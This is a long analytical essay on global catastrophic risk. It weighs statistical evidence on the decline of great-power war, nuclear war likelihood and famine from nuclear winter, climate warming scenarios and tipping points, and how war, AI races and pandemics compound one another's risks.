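### Has major war become rarer?

No war since 1945 has matched the two world wars. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that war is in long-term decline. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller thought the peace could be luck. According to the Mershon Center's *An End to War?*, he found an average of two systemic wars (wars that engulf the leading powers) per century over five centuries, or a 2% chance each year. At that rate, the chance of going 81 years without one, from 1945 to 2026, is 0.98^81, or 19%. Braumoeller said it would take 150 years of peace to establish a trend. The chance would then be 5%, a common threshold for statistical significance.

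*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) reached a similar conclusion from data on 95 wars between states. Ten large wars, each with at least 26,625 battle deaths, began between 1914 and 1939, but only five began between 1940 and 2003. Clauset simulated histories in which the risk of large wars never changed, drawing each war's size at random from the sizes of the real wars. About 62% of these histories contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. The present pattern would have to last about another century before it could be distinguished from chance.

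It is hard to tell whether a period of peace is just luck, because war sizes roughly follow a power law, in which most wars are small and a few are enormous. In Clauset's fit, about 30% of large wars that reach a given size also reach ten times that size. If the risk is constant, the chance of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War (16.6 million) is 43% per century. The Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019) reports Braumoeller's estimate of a 13% chance per century that a war's battle deaths exceed 1% of the world's population, or at least 70 million people. Extending Clauset's figures to 70 million deaths gives about 23% per century.

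Other statisticians do find a change. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled wars of all sizes and found that 1950 was the most likely date at which they became less deadly. The date is very uncertain, and *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) lists 1939 and 1965 as other candidates. That paper tries to narrow the range by tracking how often writers used anti-war words, but this works only if attitudes and battle deaths changed together. *Pi-Change* (2026) also supports a long peace, although its analysis assumed in advance that 1914 and 1939 were likely turning points.

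The two sides also measure war differently. Pinker uses deaths as a share of population, while Clauset uses the number of deaths. Clauset objects that population has grown so fast that dividing by it nearly always makes war appear to decline. The share is the right measure of a person's chance of dying in a war. But using it to predict how large wars will become assumes that wars grow with the population, and Clauset finds little evidence that they do.

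With so few large wars, a failure to find a trend is only weak evidence that nothing changed. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the annual risk of great-power war stayed at 2% or fell to 0.5% after 1945. The chance of 81 years without such a war is 67% at the lower rate and 19% at the higher one. This gives a Bayes factor of about 3.4, which raises the probability of the lower rate from 50% to 77%. Averaged over both possibilities with these updated weights, the chance of a great-power war in the next 100 years is still about 50%.

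The chance that such a war would grow is even less certain. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) examined yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008. Deaths were about as likely to rise tenfold from one year to the next as to fall tenfold. Very large civil wars tended to subside, but wars between states carried a persistent risk of further escalation. Only 18 of the wars between states lasted long enough to measure, and none was a nuclear war, which could escalate within hours. A commenter on *Can a war cause human extinction?* says that about a third of the standard record of wars predates 1900 and argues that a war across several continents was impossible then.

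Nuclear weapons may explain the long peace, since leaders who expect a war to destroy them have a strong reason not to fight. If so, great-power wars have become rarer, but the worst of them could be far deadlier than any war on record.

### How likely is nuclear war?

If a yearly risk *p* stays constant, the risk over a century is 1 − (1 − *p*)^100. A risk of 1% a year becomes 63%, and 0.3% a year becomes 26%. The table converts several forecasts that Williams and colleagues made or collected.

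| Event and forecasters | Forecast | Per year | Per century at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any nuclear attack (79 security experts, 2005) | 20% in 10 years | 2.2% | 89% |
| Nuclear weapons used in combat (11 nuclear experts, 1997) | 29% in 50 years | 0.68% | 49% |
| At least 10 million deaths (110 experts, 2024) | 5% by 2045 | 0.25% | 22% |
| At least 10 million deaths (41 superforecasters, 2024) | 1% by 2045 | 0.05% | 5% |

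The forecasts cover different events, and a single bomb would count only in the first two rows. No nuclear attack occurred in the ten years after the 2005 survey, but its experts had given that outcome an 80% chance, so we can learn little about their accuracy from the result.

The risk over a century also depends on whether the annual risk stays constant. If it started at 1% a year and halved every 20 years, the total would be about 25%, instead of the 63% from a constant 1%. New dangers could instead raise the total.

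The median expert in 2024 put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 at 25%, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, from 5% to 10%. Multiplying 25% by 10% gives 2.5%, so scenarios in which China invades account for about half of the experts' total risk of 5%. Fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the risk, but the experts gave such fighting only a 5% chance and the superforecasters 1.8%.

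### What had changed by late 2026?

Ord raised his assessment of nuclear risk mainly because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The invasion prompted calls for a no-fly zone, which could have led American and Russian forces to shoot at each other. That war is nearing its fifth anniversary, as Croucher notes in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026), while the United States and Iran maintain rival blockades around the Strait of Hormuz. India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, fought each other directly in May 2025. According to SIPRI, India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, though both sides took steps to avoid escalation.

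New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. The News International's *Are Russia-US arms talks heading for a restart?* (2026) reports that in September the Kremlin called new talks long overdue.

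On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a statement Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first made in 1985. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has consistently rejected three-way cuts because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. The summit probably did little to reduce the risk, since the median participant in the 2024 survey thought summits between adversaries wouldn't change it.

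States held about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, slightly fewer than in 2023, because Russia and the United States are still dismantling retired ones. But 9,745 were available for use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier (Kristensen and Korda, *World nuclear forces*, 2026). China now has about 620 warheads and is adding them faster than any other country. Even if it passed 1,000 by 2030, it would have only about a quarter as many as either Russia or the United States. In March, France's president ordered an increase in the country's warheads.

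Together, these changes raise the risk, but the forecasters had foreseen some of them. New START's expiry date was public, and many of the more worried participants in 2024 cited weakening arms control, so their estimates probably already allowed for the treaty's expiry. The usable stockpile has grown by only about 1.4%, too little to make a war noticeably deadlier. If the other events doubled the yearly risk from 0.3% to 0.6%, the risk over a century would rise from 26% to 45%.

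### How would a nuclear war kill a billion people?

The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed more than 100,000 people. A war with thousands of much larger weapons could kill hundreds of millions through blast, heat and radiation. Those direct deaths would probably still be less than a tenth of humanity, so most estimates above a billion deaths depend on famine.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, sets out how fires in cities could lead to famine elsewhere:

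1. Heat from the explosions ignites buildings and vegetation, sometimes kilometres away. The blast puts out some fires but leaves smouldering rubble that can start others.
2. Where there is enough fuel, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, and the rising hot air carries soot upwards.
3. Rain soon removes soot from the lower atmosphere. In the stratosphere, above most weather, soot can stay for years and spread around the world.
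4. The soot blocks sunlight. The land cools quickly, and rainfall changes within about two weeks. Smoke and nitrogen oxides also damage the ozone layer, so more ultraviolet light reaches the ground.
5. Crops fail for lack of warmth, light and water, including in countries far from the war.

Soot can also lift itself, because it absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it. Schiff's *Nuclear Winter Update* cites satellite evidence that smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 rose far into the stratosphere this way.

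The figure of more than 5 billion deaths comes from Xia and colleagues (2022), who combined climate simulations with models of crops, fisheries and livestock. The table shows four of their six scenarios, which assume that countries stop trading food.

| War | Warheads | Soot in the stratosphere | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 100 | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
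| India and Pakistan | 250 | 16 million tonnes | 52 million | 926 million |
| India and Pakistan | 500, more powerful | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia | 4,400 | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The smallest war would not be a global catastrophe by the 10% threshold, but the other three would. By these estimates, a war between two regional powers could therefore kill more than a tenth of humanity even if no great power joined.

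### The dispute over soot

Critics mostly accept that 150 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere would be disastrous, but they doubt that so much would get there. Reisner and colleagues (2018), at Los Alamos National Laboratory, simulated fires from a regional war with 100 warheads and found that most of the soot stayed too low to cause lasting cooling. Scientists who had predicted a nuclear winter replied that the simulated area, a suburb, contained too little fuel for a firestorm.

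The National Academies found faults in earlier studies that would tend to exaggerate the effects. Many examined wars with tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than exist now. Some assumed that a country would use its whole arsenal, although about half is more likely. The review's largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, less than half as many as Xia and colleagues' scenario of a war between the United States and Russia. That war would require more than the 4,012 warheads that SIPRI estimates all countries together have deployed.

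Other uncertainties could raise or lower the estimates. Researchers know little about how much fuel modern cities contain, how rubble burns, or how quickly rain would remove the soot. The committee did no modelling of its own, did not estimate the effects of its four scenarios, and left out radioactive fallout. When it presented its findings, it advised researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. The review gives good reason to distrust precise famine estimates, but it contains no lower figure to replace them.

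The ranking doesn't require precise estimates. Suppose Xia and colleagues overestimated the soot from a war between the United States and Russia by a factor of ten. The war would then produce 15 million tonnes, close to the amount in the second row of the table, and about 900 million people would go hungry on top of 360 million direct deaths. That would still be a global catastrophe. If they overestimated the soot by a factor of fifty, famine would probably kill fewer people than the weapons, and the total death toll could fall below 800 million.

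### From war to extinction

A simple chain shows how these uncertainties affect the risk of extinction. The values are illustrative:

- A 0.3% yearly risk, slightly above the 2024 experts' figure, gives a 26% chance per century of a nuclear war that kills at least 10 million people.
- There is a 20% chance that such a war becomes a full-scale exchange.
- There is a 1% chance that a full-scale exchange leads to human extinction.

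26% × 20% × 1% is 0.052%, or about 1 in 1,900. The first two steps give a 5.2% chance of full-scale war, almost the same as Ord's 5%. Ord uses 2% for the last step because he counts permanent collapse as well as extinction. Using 2% here gives 1 in 960, close to his 1 in 1,000.

| Step | Low and high values | Resulting extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war this century | 5% to 63% | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 790 |
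| Escalation to a full-scale exchange | 5% to 50% | 1 in 7,700 to 1 in 770 |
| Extinction after a full-scale exchange | 0.1% to 10% | 1 in 19,000 to 1 in 190 |

Doubling any one of the three values doubles the result. The last step matters most because it is the least certain.

The last step would have to rise from 1% to about 19% for the estimate to reach the 1% that the tournament specialists gave for extinction by an engineered pathogen. The evidence doesn't support such a large increase. Ord knows of no way for existing arsenals to kill everyone, and Australia and New Zealand could probably still grow food during a nuclear winter. Much larger arsenals could change this, so the end of New START may matter more in the long run than it does now.

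### How the ranking changes with the measure

Now suppose the last step is a 50% chance that a full-scale war kills a billion people. The chain becomes 26% × 20% × 50%, or 2.6% (1 in 38). If one in twenty of the smaller nuclear wars also killed a billion people through famine, the total would rise by about one percentage point, to 3.6%.

On this measure, the likelihood of war becomes the most important uncertainty. The estimate for the last step can now at most double, whereas raising the chance of nuclear war from 5% to 63% raises the first result from 0.5% to 6.3%. Preventing a billion deaths therefore depends relatively more on diplomacy and crisis management, while preventing extinction depends relatively more on food reserves and the ability to rebuild.

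Nuclear war then has a good claim to second place, behind AI. The total of 3.6% is close to the 4% that the tournament's superforecasters gave a nuclear catastrophe, and above the 0.8% that superforecasters and the 3% that specialists gave an engineered pandemic. AI could erase this small lead over pandemics by helping people who want to cause outbreaks. For existential risk, nuclear war stays third, behind AI and engineered pandemics.

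Great-power war that stays conventional belongs lower in the ranking. The Second World War killed about 3% of humanity, including civilians, so a conventional war would have to kill more than three times that share to reach the 10% threshold. Extending Clauset's power law to that threshold gives roughly a 7% chance per century of 800 million battle deaths. But 800 million is almost fifty times the largest toll in the data, and armies would struggle to kill so many people without nuclear or biological weapons. Deaths from those weapons would already count under nuclear war or engineered pandemics.

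The two war risks shouldn't be added together, because some wars would count as both. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a great-power war this century and a 26% chance of a nuclear war, and that two-fifths of nuclear wars would be between great powers. The overlap is about 10%, so the chance of at least one is 66%, not 76%. Preventing a great-power war would also remove that 10% and some of the other dangers that such a war would make worse.

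Nuclear war would rank higher still if people ranked threats by the value of extra work. The experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues thought that $500 million would raise the chance of a secure crisis communications network among nuclear-armed states from 15% to 25%, and that the network would cut the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by a quarter. They put that risk at 5%, so the spending would reduce it by 0.125 percentage points. If the catastrophe killed exactly 10 million people, that would save 12,500 expected lives at about $40,000 each. The superforecasters were more sceptical at every step, and their median estimates give a cost of about $420,000 per life. Both figures would be lower if the war killed more than 10 million people, as any global catastrophe would.

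## Is climate change ranked too low?

In 2020 Ord gave climate change the same 1 in 1,000 chance of existential catastrophe as nuclear war, and his later revision put it last of the five. The danger from climate change depends on how much greenhouse gas people emit, how much warming the gas causes, and how much damage the warming does. Since 2020, researchers have learned a lot about emissions and warming but much less about the damage.

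### How much will people emit?

Many of the most alarming climate studies used a pathway called RCP8.5, in which yearly carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use grows fivefold. The world would then warm by about 4.5°C. Hausfather, Peters and Forster write in *On the death of RCP8.5* that the pathway was meant as a worst case, near the 90th percentile of futures without climate policy. Many people later mistook it for business as usual.

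Climate modellers have now dropped the high-emissions scenario RCP8.5. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7* (Van Vuuren, 2026) presents the scenarios that will inform the next assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on climate. Emissions as high as RCP8.5's have become "implausible" because renewable energy is cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies, and emissions have grown more slowly. Emissions rose by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 but 0.8% a year since 2016 (Carbon Brief, *UNEP*, 2026).

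In the highest of the new CMIP7 emissions scenarios, governments roll back existing policies and the world warms by 3.3°C by 2100. The highest scenarios in the three previous IPCC assessments reached 4.6–4.9°C (Hausfather 2026, *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*).

The UN Environment Programme's latest projection, from October 2026, is 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges (Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026)). The *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) also projected 2.8°C under current policies, down from 3.1°C a year earlier, but a change of method accounted for 0.1°C of that fall.

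Some analysts expect less warming. *Plausible Scenarios Still Indicate 2°C to 3°C* (Pielke, 2026) kept only the scenarios that fit recent emissions and near-term energy forecasts. Median warming in those scenarios was 2.1°C, and none had a central estimate above 3°C.

### How much warming would that cause?

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere traps roughly 4 extra watts of heat per square metre, and the planet warms until it sends that much more heat back to space. This total warming is called the climate sensitivity. If each degree of warming sends another 1.33 watts per square metre to space, the planet warms by 3°C. If each degree sends only 1 watt, it warms by 4°C, and at 0.8 watts it warms by 5°C.

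Without feedbacks, a doubling of CO2 would cause about 1.2°C of warming. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, and changes in clouds and ice add to the effect. Clouds are especially hard to predict, and the likely range for warming barely moved from 1.5–4.5°C in the four decades after scientists proposed it. In 2021 the IPCC narrowed it to 2.5–4°C, using evidence from ancient climates, the warming so far, and studies of individual feedbacks.

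"Likely" here means a chance of about two in three, so the old range left about a 17% chance that sensitivity was above 4.5°C. Fitting a lognormal distribution (a skewed bell curve) to each range suggests that this chance fell to about 9%, and that the chance of a sensitivity above 6°C fell from about 7% to 1%. The average hardly changed, rising from about 3.0°C to 3.1°C, because the IPCC ruled out low values as well as high ones.

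Later evidence hasn't overturned the new range. *Statistical Noise and Missing Forcing Limit Estimates of Earth's Feedback* (2026) still uses it. Myhre and colleagues reported in *Science* (2025) that the growing gap between the heat Earth absorbs and the heat it gives off may count against models with low sensitivity. That would make mild outcomes less likely, but it wouldn't make extreme ones much more likely. According to Future Earth's *10 New Insights in Climate Science 2026/2027* (2026), the gap is still growing, and the heat already stored in the oceans will cause further warming for decades.

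### How likely is warming above 4°C?

Willis and colleagues put the probability of warming above 4°C at less than 1%. Their summary gives no end date for this figure, although Congress had asked about the next 30 years. The figure is surely right over 30 years, since on current policies the world won't pass even 2°C until around 2050, but it looks too low over longer periods.

The table shows estimates for two emissions paths. The 2100 figures are from Hausfather, Peters and Forster, except the 14%, which comes from a lognormal fit to their range. The 2150 figures are from Hausfather's *My new NYT op-ed on climate change risk* (2026).

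| Emissions path | Median warming in 2100 | 5–95% range in 2100 | Above 4°C in 2100 | Above 4°C by 2150 | Above 5°C by 2150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policies continue | 2.8°C | 2.1–3.7°C | 2% | 30% | 6% |
| Governments roll policies back | 3.3°C | 2.5–4.4°C | about 14% | 70% | 30% |

Each probability applies only if the world follows that path. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 60% chance that current policies continue, a 20% chance of a rollback, and a 20% chance of stronger policies, which make 4°C very unlikely. The chance of passing 4°C by 2100 would be about 4%. If emissions instead follow the path Pielke expects, the chance is far below 1%. The figure from Willis and colleagues is therefore defensible for 2100 only if governments do considerably more than they do now.

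In a comment on Hausfather's post, Pielke objected that the scenarios were never meant as forecasts, especially not to 2150. Van Vuuren also declined to give them probabilities. The objection is fair, and a 30% chance of passing 4°C by 2150 depends on more than a century of roughly current policy. But even if emissions are lower, the table shows that ending the analysis in 2100 leaves out much of the risk, because temperatures keep rising until net emissions reach zero.

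The range for any one path could also widen. Most earlier simulations fixed the amount of carbon dioxide in the air in advance. Most of the new ones will calculate how much the land and oceans absorb as the world warms, which adds another source of uncertainty.

### What would the warming do?

At the coldest point of the last ice age, the world was only about 6°C colder than before industrialisation, so 4°C of warming would be an enormous change. Land is also warming about 50% faster than the world as a whole.

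Heat kills even a healthy person resting in the shade when sweating can no longer cool the body. Sherwood and Huber (2010) calculated that some regions would begin to pass this limit at about 7°C of global warming, and that most of the places where people now live would pass it at 11–12°C. Much milder heat also kills people, especially those who are old or work outdoors, but extinction from heat alone would take far more warming than any current projection.

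Food losses would affect more people. Hultgren and colleagues (2025), in *Nature*, estimated that each additional degree of warming cuts global crop production by 120 calories per person per day, or 4.4% of recommended consumption, even after farmers adapt. Another 1.5°C would cut it by about 7% of recommended consumption. That could push many poor people into hunger, but the loss is small and gradual compared with a nuclear winter, which could leave billions without food within two years. The larger danger is that harvests fail in several major farming regions in the same year, and estimates of average losses are of little use in judging that risk.

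The World Bank estimated in 2021 that climate change could force up to 216 million people to move within their own countries by 2050. Strong action on emissions and development could reduce this to 44 million. Moving is often how people survive, though large migrations could add to conflicts.

Bressler (2021) estimated that deaths from changing temperatures would total 83 million by 2100 if the world warmed by 4.1°C, and 9 million if it warmed by 2.4°C. By the forecasting studies' definition, a global catastrophe requires about 160 million deaths a year for five years. Bressler's higher figure averages about one million a year. It leaves out famine, floods and war, but even ten times as many deaths would fall far short of the threshold.

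### Tipping points

A tipping point is a level of warming beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing by itself, even if the warming stops. Armstrong McKay and colleagues (2022) reviewed the evidence on 16 of them, including these five:

| Part of the climate system | Warming that would tip it (range) | Time for the change | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C (0.8–3°C) | 10,000 years | About 7 m of sea-level rise |
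| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C (1–3°C) | 2,000 years | About 3 m of sea-level rise |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5°C (2–6°C) | 100 years | Loss of forest, some extra warming |
| Northern permafrost | 4°C (3–6°C) | 50 years | 0.2–0.4°C of extra warming |
| Atlantic circulation | 4°C (1.4–8°C) | 50 years | Colder northern Europe, shifted tropical rains |

The ice sheets are the closest to tipping, but they would melt over many centuries. People could move away from the coasts in that time, at enormous cost. Tipping changes that could happen within a lifetime would probably take more warming to trigger. None of the five tipping points would cause runaway heating, since even a permafrost collapse would add only a few tenths of a degree.

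Many researchers worry about the Atlantic circulation because it could change quickly and affect food supplies on several continents. Warm surface water flows north, cools, sinks and returns south at depth. Warming and meltwater make the surface water lighter, so less of it sinks. In 2021 the IPCC had medium confidence that the circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100.

Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about what happens after that. Baker and colleagues simulated extreme warming or huge amounts of added fresh water in 34 climate models. The circulation weakened but did not stop, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface. In simulations that continued past 2100, Drijfhout and colleagues found that the northern part of the circulation shut down in 70% of those with high emissions, 37% with intermediate emissions and 25% with low emissions.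 The shutdown resulted from a collapse in the sinking of water in northern seas, which usually came within the next few decades.

The findings are more compatible than they sound, because Baker and colleagues count a weak circulation as one that survives, while Drijfhout and colleagues count a very weak, shallow one as shut down. A severely weakened circulation would harm people under either definition. Most of these models leave out meltwater from Greenland, so they may understate the risk.

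A 2021 report by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated that a collapse of the Atlantic's main current system on top of 2.5°C of warming would remove roughly half of the land suited to wheat and to maize. Losing that land within a few years might cause a global catastrophe. If the loss took fifty years, farmers could change crops and countries could rearrange trade, though nobody knows how well they would manage.

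### Are the worst cases understudied?

In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and ten co-authors argue that researchers have neglected the possibility that climate change could cause worldwide collapse or extinction. They cite text searches of IPCC reports showing that warming of 3°C or more gets less coverage than its likelihood deserves. Low estimates of the risk may therefore reflect a lack of research.

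They give several reasons to take the worst cases seriously:

- Climate change contributed to past mass extinctions and to the fall of some earlier societies.
- It could lead to other disasters, such as wars or epidemics.
- Many moderate harms could combine and spread through trade, finance and politics.
- It could leave humanity less able to recover from some other catastrophe.

They also estimate that, with high emissions and population growth, two billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070. About 30 million do now, mainly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast.

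Matthew Burgess, Justin Ritchie and Roger Pielke Jr. replied that catastrophic risks deserve study but that researchers already overuse scenarios with implausibly high emissions. Kemp and colleagues answered that even moderate emissions could cause severe warming if the climate responds more strongly than expected.

The table of warming probabilities supports Kemp and colleagues on that point, since current policies leave a small chance of 4°C this century and a larger one later. Both sides can also be right about the research, because thousands of studies used RCP8.5 to estimate crop yields or sea levels, but few examined whether governments and food trade would survive a 4°C world. Van Vuuren's scenarios can't show this either, because they assume climate change does no damage to the economies producing the emissions.

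Missing research is a reason to be less certain, but it doesn't show that the true risk is higher, and Ord's estimate may already allow for it. If a reader sees a 5% chance that thorough research would raise the estimated existential risk from climate change to 1 in 50, that possibility alone contributes 5% × 1/50, or 1 in 1,000, which is Ord's whole estimate. A 10% chance would imply a risk of at least 1 in 500, above Ord's 2020 figure for nuclear war.

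### Has the risk really fallen?

Ord concluded in 2024 that existential risk from climate change had fallen, because very high emissions and very high climate sensitivity now looked less likely. His reasoning is sound, since most of the risk comes from these extremes. But critics have good reasons to think the risk fell less than the retirement of RCP8.5, a very-high-emissions scenario, suggests.

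The old pathway, RCP8.5, was never the most likely future. Hausfather and colleagues compare the 2.8°C of warming expected under current policies with about 3.5°C, the average of older scenarios without new climate policy. On that comparison, policy and technology have reduced expected warming by 0.7°C. The reduction would be 1.7°C if measured from RCP8.5. Someone who always considered RCP8.5 unlikely should therefore lower their estimate of the risk by less than someone who had expected it.

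Ord's update also covers emissions and warming but not damage. In its latest review, the IPCC found that the risks at any given level of warming were higher than it had previously thought, so less warming can do as much harm as scientists once expected from more. In the new highest scenario, warming by 2150 roughly matches what RCP8.5 would have caused by 2100, so part of the danger has only been delayed.

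These points weaken the claim more for ordinary harm than for extinction. No current evidence suggests that 3°C of warming would come close to killing everyone, and the chance of extreme warming this century has fallen. Ord is probably right to lower the risk estimate, but the evidence doesn't support lowering it by as much as a factor of ten.

### What would move climate change up the list?

Climate change ranks last of the five for extinction risk, but it is by far the most certain to cause serious, lasting harm. It is already causing such harm, and warming of more than 1.5°C is now unavoidable, according to the UN summary reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Some of the ice loss will continue for thousands of years. This is consistent with the high ranking of extreme weather in the World Economic Forum's survey.

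Climate change also ranks higher when risks are compared by expected deaths this century. The earlier illustration gave about 70 million for nuclear weapons and 60 million for AI. Bressler's range of 9 to 83 million for climate change is of the same order, even though it covers only deaths from temperature.

Climate change would rank higher for existential risk only if its worst case were much more severe. The table below uses the illustrative 4% chance that warming passes 4°C by 2100, and assumes that all of the existential risk comes from scenarios where this happens.

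| To match | Share of worlds above 4°C that would have to end humanity's potential |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 (Ord) | 2.5% |
| Extinction by engineered pathogens at 1% (tournament specialists) | 25% |
| Engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 (Ord) | 83% |
| AI at 1 in 10 (Ord) | Impossible, since it would exceed 100% |

A modest change in the evidence could therefore move climate change above nuclear war, but it would take a very large change to move it above engineered pandemics. The evidence could change if researchers discovered a strong feedback that current models miss. In a 2019 simulation by Schneider and colleagues, low clouds over the subtropical oceans broke up when carbon dioxide reached about 1,200 parts per million, nearly three times today's level, and the world warmed by another 8°C. Even RCP8.5, a scenario with very high emissions, does not reach that concentration before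 2100. If researchers found that the clouds could break up at half that concentration, the risk estimates would have to rise sharply.

Even if research proved that warming above 4°C always kills a tenth of humanity within five years, that would put the risk of global catastrophe this century at only 4%, the same as the superforecasters' estimate for nuclear weapons. Evidence about the 2.5–3°C that most analysts expect would matter more, because that much warming is so likely. If research showed a 20% chance that the Atlantic circulation would fail abruptly this century, and a 30% chance that the resulting famine would kill 800 million people within five years, this alone would add 6 percentage points to the risk. Climate change would then rank above nuclear war for global catastrophe, even if its extinction risk stayed the same.

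## How much does the order change when the threats worsen one another?

Climate change ranks last for existential risk when people count only the catastrophes it would cause directly. But it could also make war more likely, and a war could make AI or engineered pandemics more dangerous. A ranking that leaves out these links may underrate threats that do most of their harm by worsening other threats.

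### Two ways to credit a threat

One way to credit a threat is to count the catastrophes it directly causes. Another is to ask how much the total risk would fall if the threat disappeared. Epidemiologists do the latter when they estimate how much disease is due to a cause such as obesity. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, gives their formula:

share removed = (P(D) − P(D | no exposure)) / P(D)

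P(D) is the probability of disease in the whole population, and P(D | no exposure) is the probability among unexposed people. For existential risk, D is an existential catastrophe and the exposure is a threat such as war.

The two methods can give very different answers. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 possible futures end in existential catastrophe, in these ways:

| How the catastrophe happens | Futures |
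|---|---|
| Developers lose control of an AI system in peacetime | 50 |
| Developers rush an AI system during a great-power war and lose control of it | 20 |
| Someone releases an engineered pathogen, with no help from AI and no war | 20 |
| A state uses AI to design a pathogen and releases it during a great-power war | 10 |

AI directly causes 70 of the 100 catastrophes, pathogens cause 30 and war causes none. But if every step in each story was necessary, removing AI would prevent 80, removing pathogens 30 and removing war 30. These numbers add up to 140 rather than 100 because the 30 wartime catastrophes each count towards more than one threat.

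Levine points out that such shares usually add up to more than 100%. If high blood pressure and high cholesterol were both necessary for a heart attack, the heart attack would count fully towards each one's share. Researchers still debate whether shares from a single statistical model may add up to more than 100%, according to Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions*. Ord made the same point as Levine about existential risk to Wiblin and colleagues. After one threat is removed, removing another may achieve less than its share suggests. In the example of AI and war, removing war after AI would prevent nothing more.

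The 2026 panel's experts disagreed about AI's share of the total risk partly because some counted every disaster in which AI played a part.

### A worked example

Suppose that existential risk this century is 8% without a great-power war and 14% with one, and that such a war has a 20% chance of happening. The total risk is then 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 14%, or 9.2%. Preventing the war would lower the total to 8%, a fall of 1.2 percentage points, which is twelve times Ord's estimate for nuclear war.

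Suppose climate change raises the chance of war from 20% to 22%. Since a war adds six percentage points of existential risk, the two-point increase in the chance of war adds 0.12 percentage points. This is slightly more than Ord's whole estimate for climate change, so one modest link could double the existential risk attributed to it.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them:

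| Chance of war | Existential risk if there is a war | Total risk | Points removed by preventing war | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8.4% | 0.4 | 5% |
| 20% | 14% | 9.2% | 1.2 | 13% |
| 20% | 20% | 10.4% | 2.4 | 23% |
| 50% | 14% | 11% | 3.0 | 27% |

The last row uses a 50% chance of war, roughly the earlier estimate that allowed that great-power wars may have become rarer since 1945. At that chance, war accounts for almost as much risk as the 3.3% Ord gives for engineered pandemics. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* puts the chance that a war would itself seriously damage humanity's long-term future this century at 0.05–2%, excluding indirect effects such as countries failing to cooperate on AI safety.

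The calculation assumes that war causes all of the six-point gap. Some of the gap may come from the hostility that leads to war, which could make countries careless with AI even without any fighting. If hostility alone accounts for half the gap, preventing the fighting removes only 0.6 points.

The method of prevention matters too. Levine argues that a removable share means little unless somebody can name an intervention that would remove the cause and change nothing else. Better diets and liposuction might reduce obesity equally, but they wouldn't save the same number of lives. Similarly, great powers could avoid war by settling their disputes or by building larger nuclear arsenals to deter one another, but larger arsenals would make a war deadlier if deterrence failed.

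Ord doubts that combinations of rare disasters add much risk. If two independent catastrophes each have a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. Worsening a risk that is already small also adds little. If there were a 1 in 20 chance of extreme warming, and extreme warming made extinction by a natural pandemic ten times as likely, Ord's 1 in 10,000 estimate for natural pandemics would rise by less than half.

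His argument is weaker when the first event is common and the second risk is large. Ord himself suggested that the strain that ordinary warming puts on governments might raise the risks from AI and engineered pandemics by about a tenth. On his figures, that would account for roughly 1.2 percentage points of risk, a little above the 0.1–1% he guessed for climate change as a risk factor. He described both estimates as rough sketches.

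### Rivalry and unsafe AI

The case that rivalry makes AI more dangerous rests mostly on theoretical argument so far. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a country racing for advanced AI could be overtaken, start a war, or lose control of the technology. A government that expects the winner to dominate the world has a strong reason to neglect safety.

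The AI race could also make war more likely. Governments can't measure a rival's AI as easily as they can count its missiles, so both sides might expect to win a war. A government might attack early if it feared that a rival's AI would soon find its nuclear submarines. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could keep submarines hidden. Rendall and colleagues reply that even an unjustified fear could make leaders quicker to attack in a crisis. They also list ways AI could help keep the peace, such as monitoring arms agreements. And they don't think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence.

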